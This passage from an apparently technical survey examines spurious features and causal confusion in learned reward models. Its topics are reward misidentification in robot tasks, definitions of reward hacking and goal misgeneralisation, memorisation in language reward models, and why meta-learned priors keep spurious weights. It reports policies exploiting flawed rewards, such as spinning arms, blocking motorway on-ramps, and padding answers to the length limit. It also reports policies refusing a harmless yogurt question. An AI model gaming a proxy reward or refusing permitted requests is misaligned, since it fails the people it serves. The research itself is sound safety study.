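Srivastava and colleagues list response length among the spurious attributes. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of mathematics, where changing a solution's length should not change its reward if its quality stays the same. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, by contrast, treat conciseness as something people want to a degree that depends on the task. They suggest a reward of the form $\beta(z-\gamma)^2$, where $z$ is the response's conciseness and $\gamma$ is the best level, which is higher for a summary than for creative writing.

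Suppose $\beta=-0.25$ and conciseness runs from 0 to 10, with a best level of 8 for summaries and 4 for stories. Raising conciseness from 5 to 7 adds 2 to the reward of a summary and subtracts 2 from the reward of a story. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the more concise version 88% of the time for summaries and 12% for stories. But raising conciseness from 1 to 3, where answers are very wordy, increases both rewards. A cause's effect can therefore reverse between tasks over only part of its range.

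Whether length is causal or spurious depends partly on how someone changes it. Padding an answer with filler changes little besides its length, while adding a worked example also makes the answer more useful.

The brake light example comes from imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert's actions. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), a camera shows the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system learns to brake only when the light is already on. But the light is an effect of braking, so switching it on by hand would not change what the driver does. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. The two accounts are compatible, since the hazard makes the driver brake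 and braking turns on the light.

Michaud and colleagues adapt the example to reward learning, where the model gives positive reward to braking when the light is on. The light is hard to classify because it carries real information. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the light may be the best evidence in the image that the driver saw one. It is still spurious, because nobody would judge the driving to be better if the light came on by itself.

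Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on three simulated tasks: pushing an object, pushing it with a wall in the way, and picking up an object and placing it with a wall in the way. The new task was to pick up and place the object without a wall. Wall avoidance can still mislead the model on this task, depending on how the model represents it. If the model computes the distance to the wall, it has nothing to measure once the wall is gone. But if it has learned to reward lifting the object high, it can still measure the object's height and will give a higher reward to a needless detour.

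An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on all three tasks ranked 55% of pairs correctly in the new task, which is close to guessing. This is weak evidence that the missing wall caused the low accuracy, because the model ranked only 58% of pairs correctly on the pick-and-place task with the wall.

### Overfitting, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

A reward model that overfits relies on chance patterns in its training comparisons, so it fails on held-out comparisons from the same source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls a rule a "shortcut" if it works on held-out data from the same source but fails on different data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to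 chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their location. Likewise, a reward model's good score on a query set is evidence against overfitting but doesn't rule out a shortcut.

Relying on a spurious feature is different from reward hacking, which involves an optimiser. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and getting poor results under the true reward. In one of its examples, a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1 each to the owner, but the robot earns a reward only for the attic. The robot therefore earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have the other two clean. The attic is not a spurious feature, because it does matter to the owner and the reward just leaves out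 the other rooms. A reward model can also rely on a spurious feature before anyone optimises its reward, as when it misranks clips with the colours swapped.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking for a reward that correlates with the true one on a base policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs if optimising this reward makes the policy worse than the base policy by the true reward. In their definition, optimisation moves the policy to behaviour where the correlation fails, whereas in the new storeroom the correlation has failed before the robot moves. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly calls a reward misspecified if it ranks outputs differently from the true objective, and reserves "reward hacking" for the optimisation that exploits this. Srivastava and colleagues use "reward hacking" more loosely, for the reward model's own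 reliance on spurious attributes.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as competent pursuit of an unintended goal despite correct feedback in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game that rewards a player only for collecting a coin. During training, reaching the coin coincides with reaching the end of the level, so the player learns to run to the end. If a reward model scores redness, by contrast, the reward itself is wrong, and the policy can earn the highest possible reward and still fetch the wrong box. The distinction is less clear for the reward model itself, because it too was trained on correct labels and generalised badly. A system can have both faults.

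Researchers have no settled vocabulary for spurious reward features. Tien and colleagues use "reward misidentification" for cases where a reward model does well on held-out comparisons but leads to a bad policy. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, use "reward confusion" for a model's reliance on a feature that merely correlates with the one that matters. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Researchers also disagree about what causes the failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions earlier work on imitation that rejected causal confusion as an explanation and attributed the failures to covariate shift, a change in the situations the system meets that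 its own actions help cause.

### The argument about meta-trained reward models

The case for expecting trouble from meta-training has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Tasks share structure, so earlier tasks carry information about a new one.
2. Meta-training keeps whatever helps across the training tasks.
3. Some of what helps is not causal, or is causal only in the training tasks.
4. The new task breaks the correlation between these features and preferences, or reverses it.
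5. A few comparisons from the new task do not correct the error.
6. The adapted reward model is therefore wrong about the new task.

Tasks may share too little for meta-training to carry many spurious features to new ones. On PRISM, for instance, Cai and colleagues gained at most one percentage point over a single reward model for all users. If users share little beyond what one model already captures, meta-training has little to carry over, whether useful or harmful.

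Varied training tasks could also remove spurious features rather than preserve them. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models jointly on tasks, with the larger cube red in some and blue in others. When the models used camera images and the colours were swapped, accuracy on picking up the larger cube was 17% after training on two tasks and 53% after training on four. Meta-training might not have the same effect as this joint training.

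Real features rarely correlate perfectly, so it is unclear how much of what helps a reward model is non-causal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and following instructions in UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored chatbot responses. Enough data can separate two such features, and meta-training often uses a lot of it. However, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that neural networks rely too much on features that are easy to extract, even when other features predict the labels better.

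The correlation may also survive in the new task. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all features were more accurate than models that used only causal features, both in the original domain and in new ones. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the supposedly causal features changed their relation to the outcome between domains, while some non-causal features stayed reliable. These experiments used tabular data and had no optimiser searching for high-scoring behaviour, so they may be weak evidence about reward models.

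A few well-chosen comparisons, such as the pair of boxes with swapped colours, could be enough. In imitation learning, de Haan and colleagues resolved the confusion with orders of magnitude fewer questions to the expert than a standard method needed. Chen and colleagues chose comparisons by how much they would reveal about the reward. With the same number of comparisons, their policies were better on average than those from standard training on all six tasks, although the statistical evidence was modest. But Hwang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models hardly improved when the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000, all of them comparisons in which colour and size varied together.

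An error in the adapted reward may not make the policy worse. When Michaud and colleagues added a second goal to their grid, the learned reward function gave very different values from the true one, yet policies trained on either earned almost the same true reward. They also describe how the learned function would fail if the grid included an object that deletes every goal when the player touches it. Because the function gives a high reward when no goal is visible, a policy trained on it would head for that object and earn no true reward.

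## Evidence of causal confusion within one task or dataset

A reward model can learn the wrong feature even when the task never changes. Hwang and colleagues showed this by swapping colours at test time, and Chen and colleagues built a small benchmark of similar cases. Ordinary policy training can also reveal the error, by leading to behaviour in which the wrong feature and the right one no longer occur together.

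### High accuracy and failed policies

Tien and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of the problem in 2022, mainly on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot arm scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each simulator comes with a true reward, so the researchers could label comparisons without human annotators and use the same reward to evaluate the final policy.

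To get both good and bad behaviour to compare, they made an expert policy act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. This gave them 324 trajectories per task, and comparing every pair produced 52,326 comparisons. The test set contained every pair from another 60 trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and one on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
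|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In all three tasks, the optimiser found a bad policy that had a higher learned reward than the good one. In Reacher, the bad policy had a total learned reward of 45.0 and a true reward of −42.7, while the good policy had 3.4 and −5.6. Reinforcement learning sometimes fails to find a good policy even when the reward is right, but here the learned reward itself was wrong.

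In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Faster rotation was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the model gave it a small positive weight. A small weight does little harm while speeds stay in their usual range, but its effect grows with speed. For example, if speed varies by 2 in the training data, a weight of 0.1 changes the reward by only 0.2, but the same weight adds 5 at a speed of 50. The model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test comparisons, but none of those folded arms was spinning like this one.

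The error in Feeding was different. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward falls with the distance $|d|$, whichever side the spoon is on. The reward model learned something closer to $d$ itself. In front of the face the two agree exactly, because

$$-|d|=d\quad\text{whenever } d\le 0.$$

A spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth scores −10 under both the true rule and the learned one. At 10 cm behind the mouth, the true rule still gives −10, but the learned rule gives +10. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, so the comparisons rarely penalised the learned rule for this error. The policy trained on the learned rule moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

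Unlike a box's colour, the spoon's position affects what people want, so it is a causal feature. The model used this feature but learned the wrong relation between it and the reward. Reward misidentification covers both this mistake and reliance on spurious features.

More comparisons helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326. They made little difference in Reacher, where success rose from 4% to 10%, or in Itch Scratching, where it never rose above about 1%. The problem did not appear in a task where a simulated cheetah has to run. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was included directly in the reward model's input. With the largest dataset, the learned reward ranked the expert above the trained policy, so the poor policy in that case was due to the optimiser.

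### What makes the confusion worse

A distractor is an input that has no effect on the true reward. In the Reacher task, the inputs include the arm's joint angles and rotation speeds, but the true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the force applied at the joints. When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, the policy improved greatly, and performance fell almost linearly as more distractors were left in. Removing distractors did not help in the Feeding task, where the main error involved a causal feature.

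A small share of wrong labels also made the policy much worse without lowering test accuracy. One simulated annotator sampled its choices from the Bradley-Terry model, so it often mislabeled close comparisons, but fewer than 3% of all labels were wrong. In one case, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.

Larger reward models did not reliably fix the problem. Performance improved steadily with model size only in Feeding, which had the largest dataset. In Reacher, performance first rose and then fell below that of the smallest model.

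The largest effect came from hiding a cause of the true reward. When the reward model in Feeding could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time, so that view was enough to perform the task but not to learn the reward. With the food visible, the learned reward led to 97% success. This is well above the 60% in the main experiment, probably because this reward model was larger, so the Feeding result in the table depends partly on the training setup.

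The scratching task remained difficult even when the labels were perfect, every cause was visible and there were no distractors. A motion counts as a scratch only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. Each input matters only in combination with the others, but the reward model tended to give each one a constant weight. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

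### Why held-out accuracy did not reveal the fault

The test comparisons in this study came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training comparisons. Hardly any of them showed a spoon behind a head, so a model with the wrong rule lost almost no accuracy. Many pairs also compared competent behaviour with flailing, and a crude rule can rank those correctly.

Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, on the reward model's training data and on the behaviour that arose during policy training. They used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data, at 0.136 against 0.165 for the one learned from perfect labels. On the behaviour from policy training the order reversed, to 0.164 against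 0.130, so an engineer who chose between the two models using the training data would have picked the wrong one.

Much larger reward models make the same kind of error, and average accuracy can hide it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and a written instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one instead. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the comparison included only failures where the robot had opened the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

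The overall figure is a weighted average. If $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer, then

$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ was about 0.17. In most other failures the robot made little progress, and successes outscored those about 91% of the time. The sum is $0.17\times0.54+0.83\times0.91\approx0.85$. Robometer had apparently learned to recognise an opening drawer, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to robots that had opened the middle one.

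Test sets can also contain surface features that predict the labels. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches datasets for such features and applies it to RewardBench 2, a widely used test for reward models. In the benchmark's safety section, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal, which predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. Length and formatting predicted the labels in another section. Relying on these cues would raise a reward model's score.

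Better test sets also have a theoretical limit. An attempt to remove one bias from a reward model, such as a preference for long answers, might succeed, shift the problem to another feature or lower the true reward by overcorrecting. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that all three outcomes can produce identical results on a fixed test distribution, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in it. To tell the outcomes apart, the evaluator also has to examine responses from a policy optimised for the corrected reward.

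### What reward models for language memorise

Language models offer no simulator with a true reward, so researchers have to look for shortcuts indirectly. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, asked which comparisons a reward model can predict only after training on them. They used counterfactual memorisation, which they define for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ as

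$$\mathrm{CM}=\mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+\succ y^-)\mid\text{pair in training}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+\succ y^-)\mid\text{pair left out}\big].$$

To estimate the two averages, they trained the same reward model separately on 25 random subsets of the data. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was absent from five. They kept each user's comparisons together, so the model could not learn that person's tastes from one comparison and apply them to one it had not seen. If the model gives the correct choice an average probability of 0.9 when it has trained on a pair and 0.4 when it has not, the memorisation score is the difference, 0.5. A pair scores zero when the model predicts it equally well without training on it, because the model has learned the relevant rule from other people's data.

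The researchers used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment, which covers users in India and the United States. They described each response by 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it complied with the request, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They then used a second, small network to predict the memorisation scores from these features, which let them estimate how much each one contributed.

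In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written the response. The first turn of each conversation offers responses from up to four of 21 models. The reward model is not given the models' names, but it can learn their styles. On pairs it had not trained on, it did much worse when the user had rejected a response from a generally popular model. It did only moderately worse once it had trained on those pairs, which suggests that it had learned a general ranking of models and memorised the exceptions.

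Some of this may be legitimate, since models may be popular because they write better answers. The reward model ranked the 21 models much as users did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81, so the evidence does not show that it ignores quality. But recognising particular models would be useless in Community Alignment, where a single model wrote every response.

The reward model did badly on unseen comparisons from users with at most a secondary education, but much better after training on comparisons from this group. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics. However, nearly all of them had joined in the dataset's second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the model memorised a trait of this group from the users' prompts and choices.

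This finding is harder to interpret than the one about model identity. A fact about the user is the same for both responses in a pair, so it can affect which one the model prefers only by changing how the model weighs other features, such as length. Also, people with less education may want different answers, in which case the model would be learning a real difference between users rather than an accident of recruitment.

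The results for length and compliance are easier to interpret. The reward model predicted unseen pairs well when the user had chosen the longer or more complex response, or one that complied with the request. It had to memorise pairs where the user had chosen the shorter response or a refusal. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included some where the chosen response was a single word. The model seems to have learned that longer and more compliant answers are better, and to have memorised the exceptions individually. Those exceptions don't help it score responses to a new prompt, so it applies the general rule instead.

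These reward models were small, built on a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and training adjusted the equivalent of only 2% of those parameters. To study memorisation, the researchers trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one. They repeated the PRISM experiment with 3 billion parameters and ten subsets, and got closely matching scores and much the same ranking of features. They do not claim that the results hold above 10 billion parameters. The feature analysis shows associations rather than causes, and they did not train a policy on these rewards.

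*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports similar biases in reward models that developers already use. These models, and language models acting as judges, favoured structured responses, such as lists, 89.5% of the time and wordier responses 60.1% of the time.

### Whether a correlate is harmless while it holds

If longer answers are usually better, a reward model that favors length will usually be right, and its users may never notice that it is rewarding length rather than quality. Some evidence supports this view. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies after PPO. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model on a reward model without correcting for length, the language model's factual accuracy did not change. Adding a length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but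 the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly.

Whether a spurious correlate causes problems depends partly on the prompts. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies that refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt because a reward model trained to reward harmlessness gave refusals a high score. The problem did not arise on a dataset of harmful requests, where refusing is the right answer.

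The correlation between a proxy reward and the true reward it stands in for also depends on the policy, which optimisation changes. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars rewarded for the average speed of traffic. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes along with shorter journey times. But the optimised cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast and left everyone else waiting. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward, which rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. One score that depended mostly on length rose almost to its maximum as answers grew towards the length limit.

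Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a correlate remains safe if the policy does not move too far. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the original policy's behaviour, and let $\Delta$ be the improvement in each, measured in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how much the policy's behaviour has changed. Suppose $\rho=0.8$ and the proxy improves by 0.8. If $\chi^2=1$, the true reward must improve by at least 0.25. If $\chi^2=4$, the bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. In their test with language models, a larger reward model served as the truth. Its average score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 when they optimised a smaller reward model without restraint, and rose to 16.9 when they penalised $\chi^2$.

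Tien and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. When they penalised behaviour unlike the training data, the robots performed worse. The penalty came from a network they had trained beforehand and then froze, so the policy could exploit that network's errors as well as the reward model's. Laidlaw and colleagues kept updating the corresponding network as the policy changed, except in their language-model test. Tien and colleagues also tried adding comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour across 50 rounds, much as Christiano and colleagues recommend, but the policy still performed poorly while test error stayed very low.

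Even a policy that improves overall can get worse in a particular way. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each behaviour $\tau$ by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}.$$

When the penalty strength $\lambda$ is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the original policy's overall average, even if it is lower than the average for success. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer's average reward was 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer, 0.64 for success and 0.32 overall. Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6.

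To check the cause, the researchers edited the images to show the other drawers in their starting positions before Robometer scored the images. The average score for opening the wrong drawer fell to 0.19, and training then raised the rate of that mistake by only 1.9 points. On a real robot arm, training with the original Robometer reward raised the success rate from 11% to 18%, but the arm also opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, up from 8%.

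## Why a feature from the training tasks survives adaptation

A meta-trained reward model can start a new task with a weight on redness that all its training tasks supported. The number of new comparisons needed to remove that weight depends on how much it varied between the training tasks and on whether the comparisons separate redness from size.

### Meta-training as learning a prior

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, describe MAML as inference in a statistical model with two levels. At the upper level, a shared distribution generates the parameters of each task. At the lower level, those parameters generate the task's data. If $\theta$ describes the shared distribution, $\phi_j$ the parameters of task $j$ and $X_j$ its data, the probability of all the data is

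$$p(X\mid\theta)=\prod_j\int p(X_j\mid\phi_j)\,p(\phi_j\mid\theta)\,d\phi_j.$$

Empirical Bayes means choosing the $\theta$ that makes the data most probable, so the prior comes from earlier tasks rather than someone's judgment. The integral this requires is too hard to compute for a neural network. MAML in effect replaces it with a single estimate of $\phi_j$, found by taking a few gradient steps from $\theta$. Xu and colleagues build on this when they describe the starting point as a Gaussian prior.

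A small linear example shows what such a prior does to a spurious feature. Let $d_c$ be the difference in size between the two boxes in a comparison and $d_s$ the difference in redness, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The annotator gives a graded margin, which is a number for how much better one behaviour is than the other:

$$m=w_c\,d_c+w_s\,d_s+\varepsilon.$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. Each training task has its own weights $w_c$ and $w_s$. Meta-training estimates their means and variances across tasks, and these become the prior for the new task. Gleave and Habryka's penalty is similar but has the same strength for every weight, whereas this prior has a separate variance for each weight.

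### Why redness gets a weight at all

Redness has no effect on preferences in any of the training tasks. If the reward model could see the true size of every box, and size and colour did not match perfectly, enough data would bring the weight on redness to zero. But suppose the camera measures size only roughly. Let $a$ be the correlation between measured and true size, and $\rho$ the correlation between redness and true size. If true size has a weight of 1 and the measurement error is unrelated to colour, the best-fitting weight on redness is

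$$w_s=\frac{\rho\,(1-a^2)}{1-a^2\rho^2}.$$

With a perfect camera, $a=1$ and redness gets zero weight. With $\rho=0.9$ and $a=0.7$, redness gets a weight of 0.76 and measured size only 0.22. More training data would not change this, because redness helps predict the true size. The reward model for Tien and colleagues' feeding robot had a similar problem. It did worst when it could not observe the food and had to rely on whatever correlated with it.

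If the manufacturer's paint and the camera quality vary little across the training tasks, the weight on redness will also vary little. The example below therefore gives this weight a prior mean of 0.8 and a between-task variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1).

### When the new comparisons separate the features

Suppose the boxes in a new storeroom come in every colour regardless of size, so that the two features vary independently and the true weight on redness is 0. With a prior mean $\mu$ and a between-task variance $\tau^2$, the most probable weight after $k$ comparisons is on average about

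$$\hat w_s=\frac{\mu/\tau^2+k\cdot 0}{1/\tau^2+k}=\frac{80}{100+k}.$$

The prior counts for as much as $1/\tau^2=100$ comparisons, so it takes 100 new comparisons to halve the weight. With a variance of 1, the prior would count for only one comparison.

| New comparisons | Weight on redness, variance 0.01 | Weight on redness, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
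| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

The more consistent the feature was across the training tasks, the longer it lasts. Even with the correct weight of 1 on size, a model with a weight of 0.73 on redness misranks about 20% of pairs when both features are normally distributed. After 100 comparisons it still misranks 12%.

Keeping a weight that is consistent across tasks is usually right. For linear regression with Gaussian noise and Gaussian task weights, *A Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Meta-Learning* (2020) proves a lower bound on any method's error on a new task from the same distribution. A method that pulls the new task's weights towards a common centre, and accounts for how weights vary between tasks, comes within a constant factor of that bound. *Meta Learning MDPs with Linear Transition Models* (2022) follows the same principle in reinforcement learning, where a learner should rely less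 on its prior as it sees more of the new task, and less if tasks vary a lot.

The correction is slow because the algorithm assumes that the new storeroom resembles the old ones, not because the algorithm is faulty. A true weight of 0 is eight standard deviations from the prior mean, so it has almost no probability under the prior. The training data can also make the variance look smaller than it is. If all the boxes in the training storerooms come from one manufacturer, the weight on redness will hardly vary between those storerooms, even if it varies widely among storerooms in general.

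These figures are illustrative. Real reward models usually learn from binary labels, which carry less information than graded margins. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) points out that binary comparisons do not directly convey the scale of a person's rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label's information about the reward gap is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the preferred answer. This is at most 0.25, compared with 1 for a graded margin in the example. Halving the weight on redness would therefore take at least 400 binary comparisons instead of 100, and more if most choices were easy.

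### When the features always move together

Now suppose the new task's comparisons have the same flaw as the old ones, so $d_c=d_s$ in every pair. The new camera is good, and the true weights are 1 for size and 0 for redness. The prior means are 0.6 for size and 0.8 for redness. The variance of the weight on redness is again 0.01, but the variance of the weight on size is 1 because that weight varied more between training tasks.

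The margins now reveal only the sum of the weights. Unlimited comparisons show that this sum is 1, while the prior means add up to 1.4, so the model has to remove 0.4. The most probable way to do this is to divide the correction in proportion to the variances:

$$\hat w_c=0.6-0.4\cdot\frac{1}{1.01}\approx 0.20,\qquad \hat w_s=0.8-0.4\cdot\frac{0.01}{1.01}\approx 0.80.$$

Nearly all of the correction falls on size, the feature that matters. When one box is a unit larger and the other is a unit redder, the adapted model scores the larger box 0.59 lower, although its true score is 1 higher. Before adaptation, the model scored the larger box only 0.20 lower.

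If size and redness later vary independently, the adapted model misranks 42% of pairs, compared with 30% before adaptation. A model with no earlier training and the same prior on both weights would have learned weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and misranked 25%. The problem would not show up in the new comparisons, because the adapted model predicts all of their margins as well as the noise allows.

This happens because the comparisons lack overlap. A few comparisons in which the two features favor different boxes would help, but the number needed again depends on the prior. After unlimited comparisons of the old kind, the model would need about 15 graded comparisons between a large blue box and a small red one to rank such pairs correctly. If the weight on redness had also had a prior variance of 1, one such comparison would be enough on average. Researchers can obtain these comparisons in several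 ways, such as by altering existing pairs.

Overlap can also be present but limited. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, each comparison provides a tenth as much information about the difference between their weights as it would if the features were independent. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of correlation on chatbot responses from UltraFeedback. They labelled pairs of responses with a reward that gave a quarter of its weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions, then varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data.

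| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The accuracies in the first column hardly change, so an ordinary test would not reveal most of the damage. Both features are causal in this experiment, and the model has difficulty estimating how much each one contributes. Some overlap remained even at 0.9, so enough data would in principle have solved the problem.

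### Few gradient steps and frozen features

A real meta-learner may use the evidence less effectively than the learner in this example. In MAML, the number of gradient steps can limit the correction more than the number of comparisons does. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the comparisons, and size and redness vary independently. After $t$ steps of size $\alpha$, the model keeps a fraction $(1-\alpha)^t$ of its original weight on redness. With five steps of size 0.1, the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.47. The result is about the same for 100 comparisons as for 10,000, because extra comparisons make the average gradient more precise without making it larger.

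Grant and colleagues' formula for the variance of the implied prior leads to the same conclusion. For a single weight it reduces to

$$\frac{(1-\alpha\lambda)^{-t}-1}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss. How much the weight varied between training tasks does not appear in the formula. Meta-training can still take this into account indirectly, by rescaling features so that some weights move faster than others, as with the scale $c$ in the earlier example about answer length. Grant and colleagues also suggest learning a matrix of step sizes, which would let the prior reflect how parameters vary together.

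More steps weaken the influence of the starting point. Xu and colleagues found that their adapted rewards kept improving for up to 20 steps, even after meta-training with only one. But extra steps do not help if size and redness always vary together. The gradient is then the same for both weights, so gradient descent lowers each by 0.2 and stops at 0.4 and 0.6. The score difference on a pair where the features conflict stays at −0.20, however long training continues. A rule that stops adaptation at high accuracy would not detect the problem either, because without noise the starting weights already rank every new comparison correctly.

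Freezing the shared features makes some errors impossible to correct. Meta Reward Modeling, for example, changes only a user's weights on a few base functions. Suppose one base function is 0.6 times size plus 0.8 times redness, and the other measures the gripper's speed. Whatever weights a new user gets, redness will count for a third more than size. Reversing the sign of the first weight would correct the rankings of pairs where size and redness conflict, but it would make the rankings wrong where they agree.

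Shared features can cause errors even when each objective has its own output layer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained a reward model with one shared representation of the text and separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the original data, the people judging helpfulness had asked for assistance, while those judging harmlessness had tried to provoke harmful answers. The researchers tested the model on the opposite combinations, using artificial labels. Its accuracy was just below 55% when each objective had appeared with only one kind of prompt in training. Accuracy rose as they mixed the prompts. Separate outputs made better use of this overlap than adding the objective to the model's input did, but they did not remove the need for it.

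Pretraining on text gives a reward model another prior before it is trained on preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma, and traced differences in the values they favour to the original pretrained models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A spurious feature could therefore survive adaptation even if meta-training had never rewarded it.

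### Meta-learners that ignore the support set

So far, the new comparisons have at least had some influence on the model. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, describe meta-learners that ignore them altogether. If a single function can solve all the training tasks without looking at their support sets, meta-training has no reason to prefer a model that does look. They define complete memorisation as

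$$I(\hat y^*;\mathcal D\mid x^*,\theta)=0,$$

which means that once the query input $x^*$ and the shared parameters $\theta$ are known, the support set $\mathcal D$ carries no information about the prediction $\hat y^*$. Such a model can do well on new examples from its training tasks, so a query set drawn from those tasks will not expose it. This is different from the memorisation that Verhoeven and colleagues measured, which concerned individual comparisons.

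One test uses pictures of objects lying on a table at different angles. The model has to predict how far each object has turned from its standard orientation. With only 50 training objects, a network can recognise each one and memorise its standard orientation. For a new object, it can work out the standard orientation only from the support set. On 15 new objects, MAML had a mean squared error of 5.39. A second method, which summarises the support set and passes the summary to a prediction network, had an error of 8.48. Runs that ended in memorisation had lower training error than runs that learned to adapt, so choosing the model with the lowest training error would select one that had memorised.

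Memorisation hurts the second method more because its prediction network never learns to use the summary. MAML still takes gradient steps on the new data, although possibly from a poor starting point, and these steps aren't always enough. Yin and colleagues also tested MAML on handwritten characters, giving each character the same label in every task. With one example of each of 20 new characters, MAML reached 7.8% accuracy, barely above the 5% expected from guessing.

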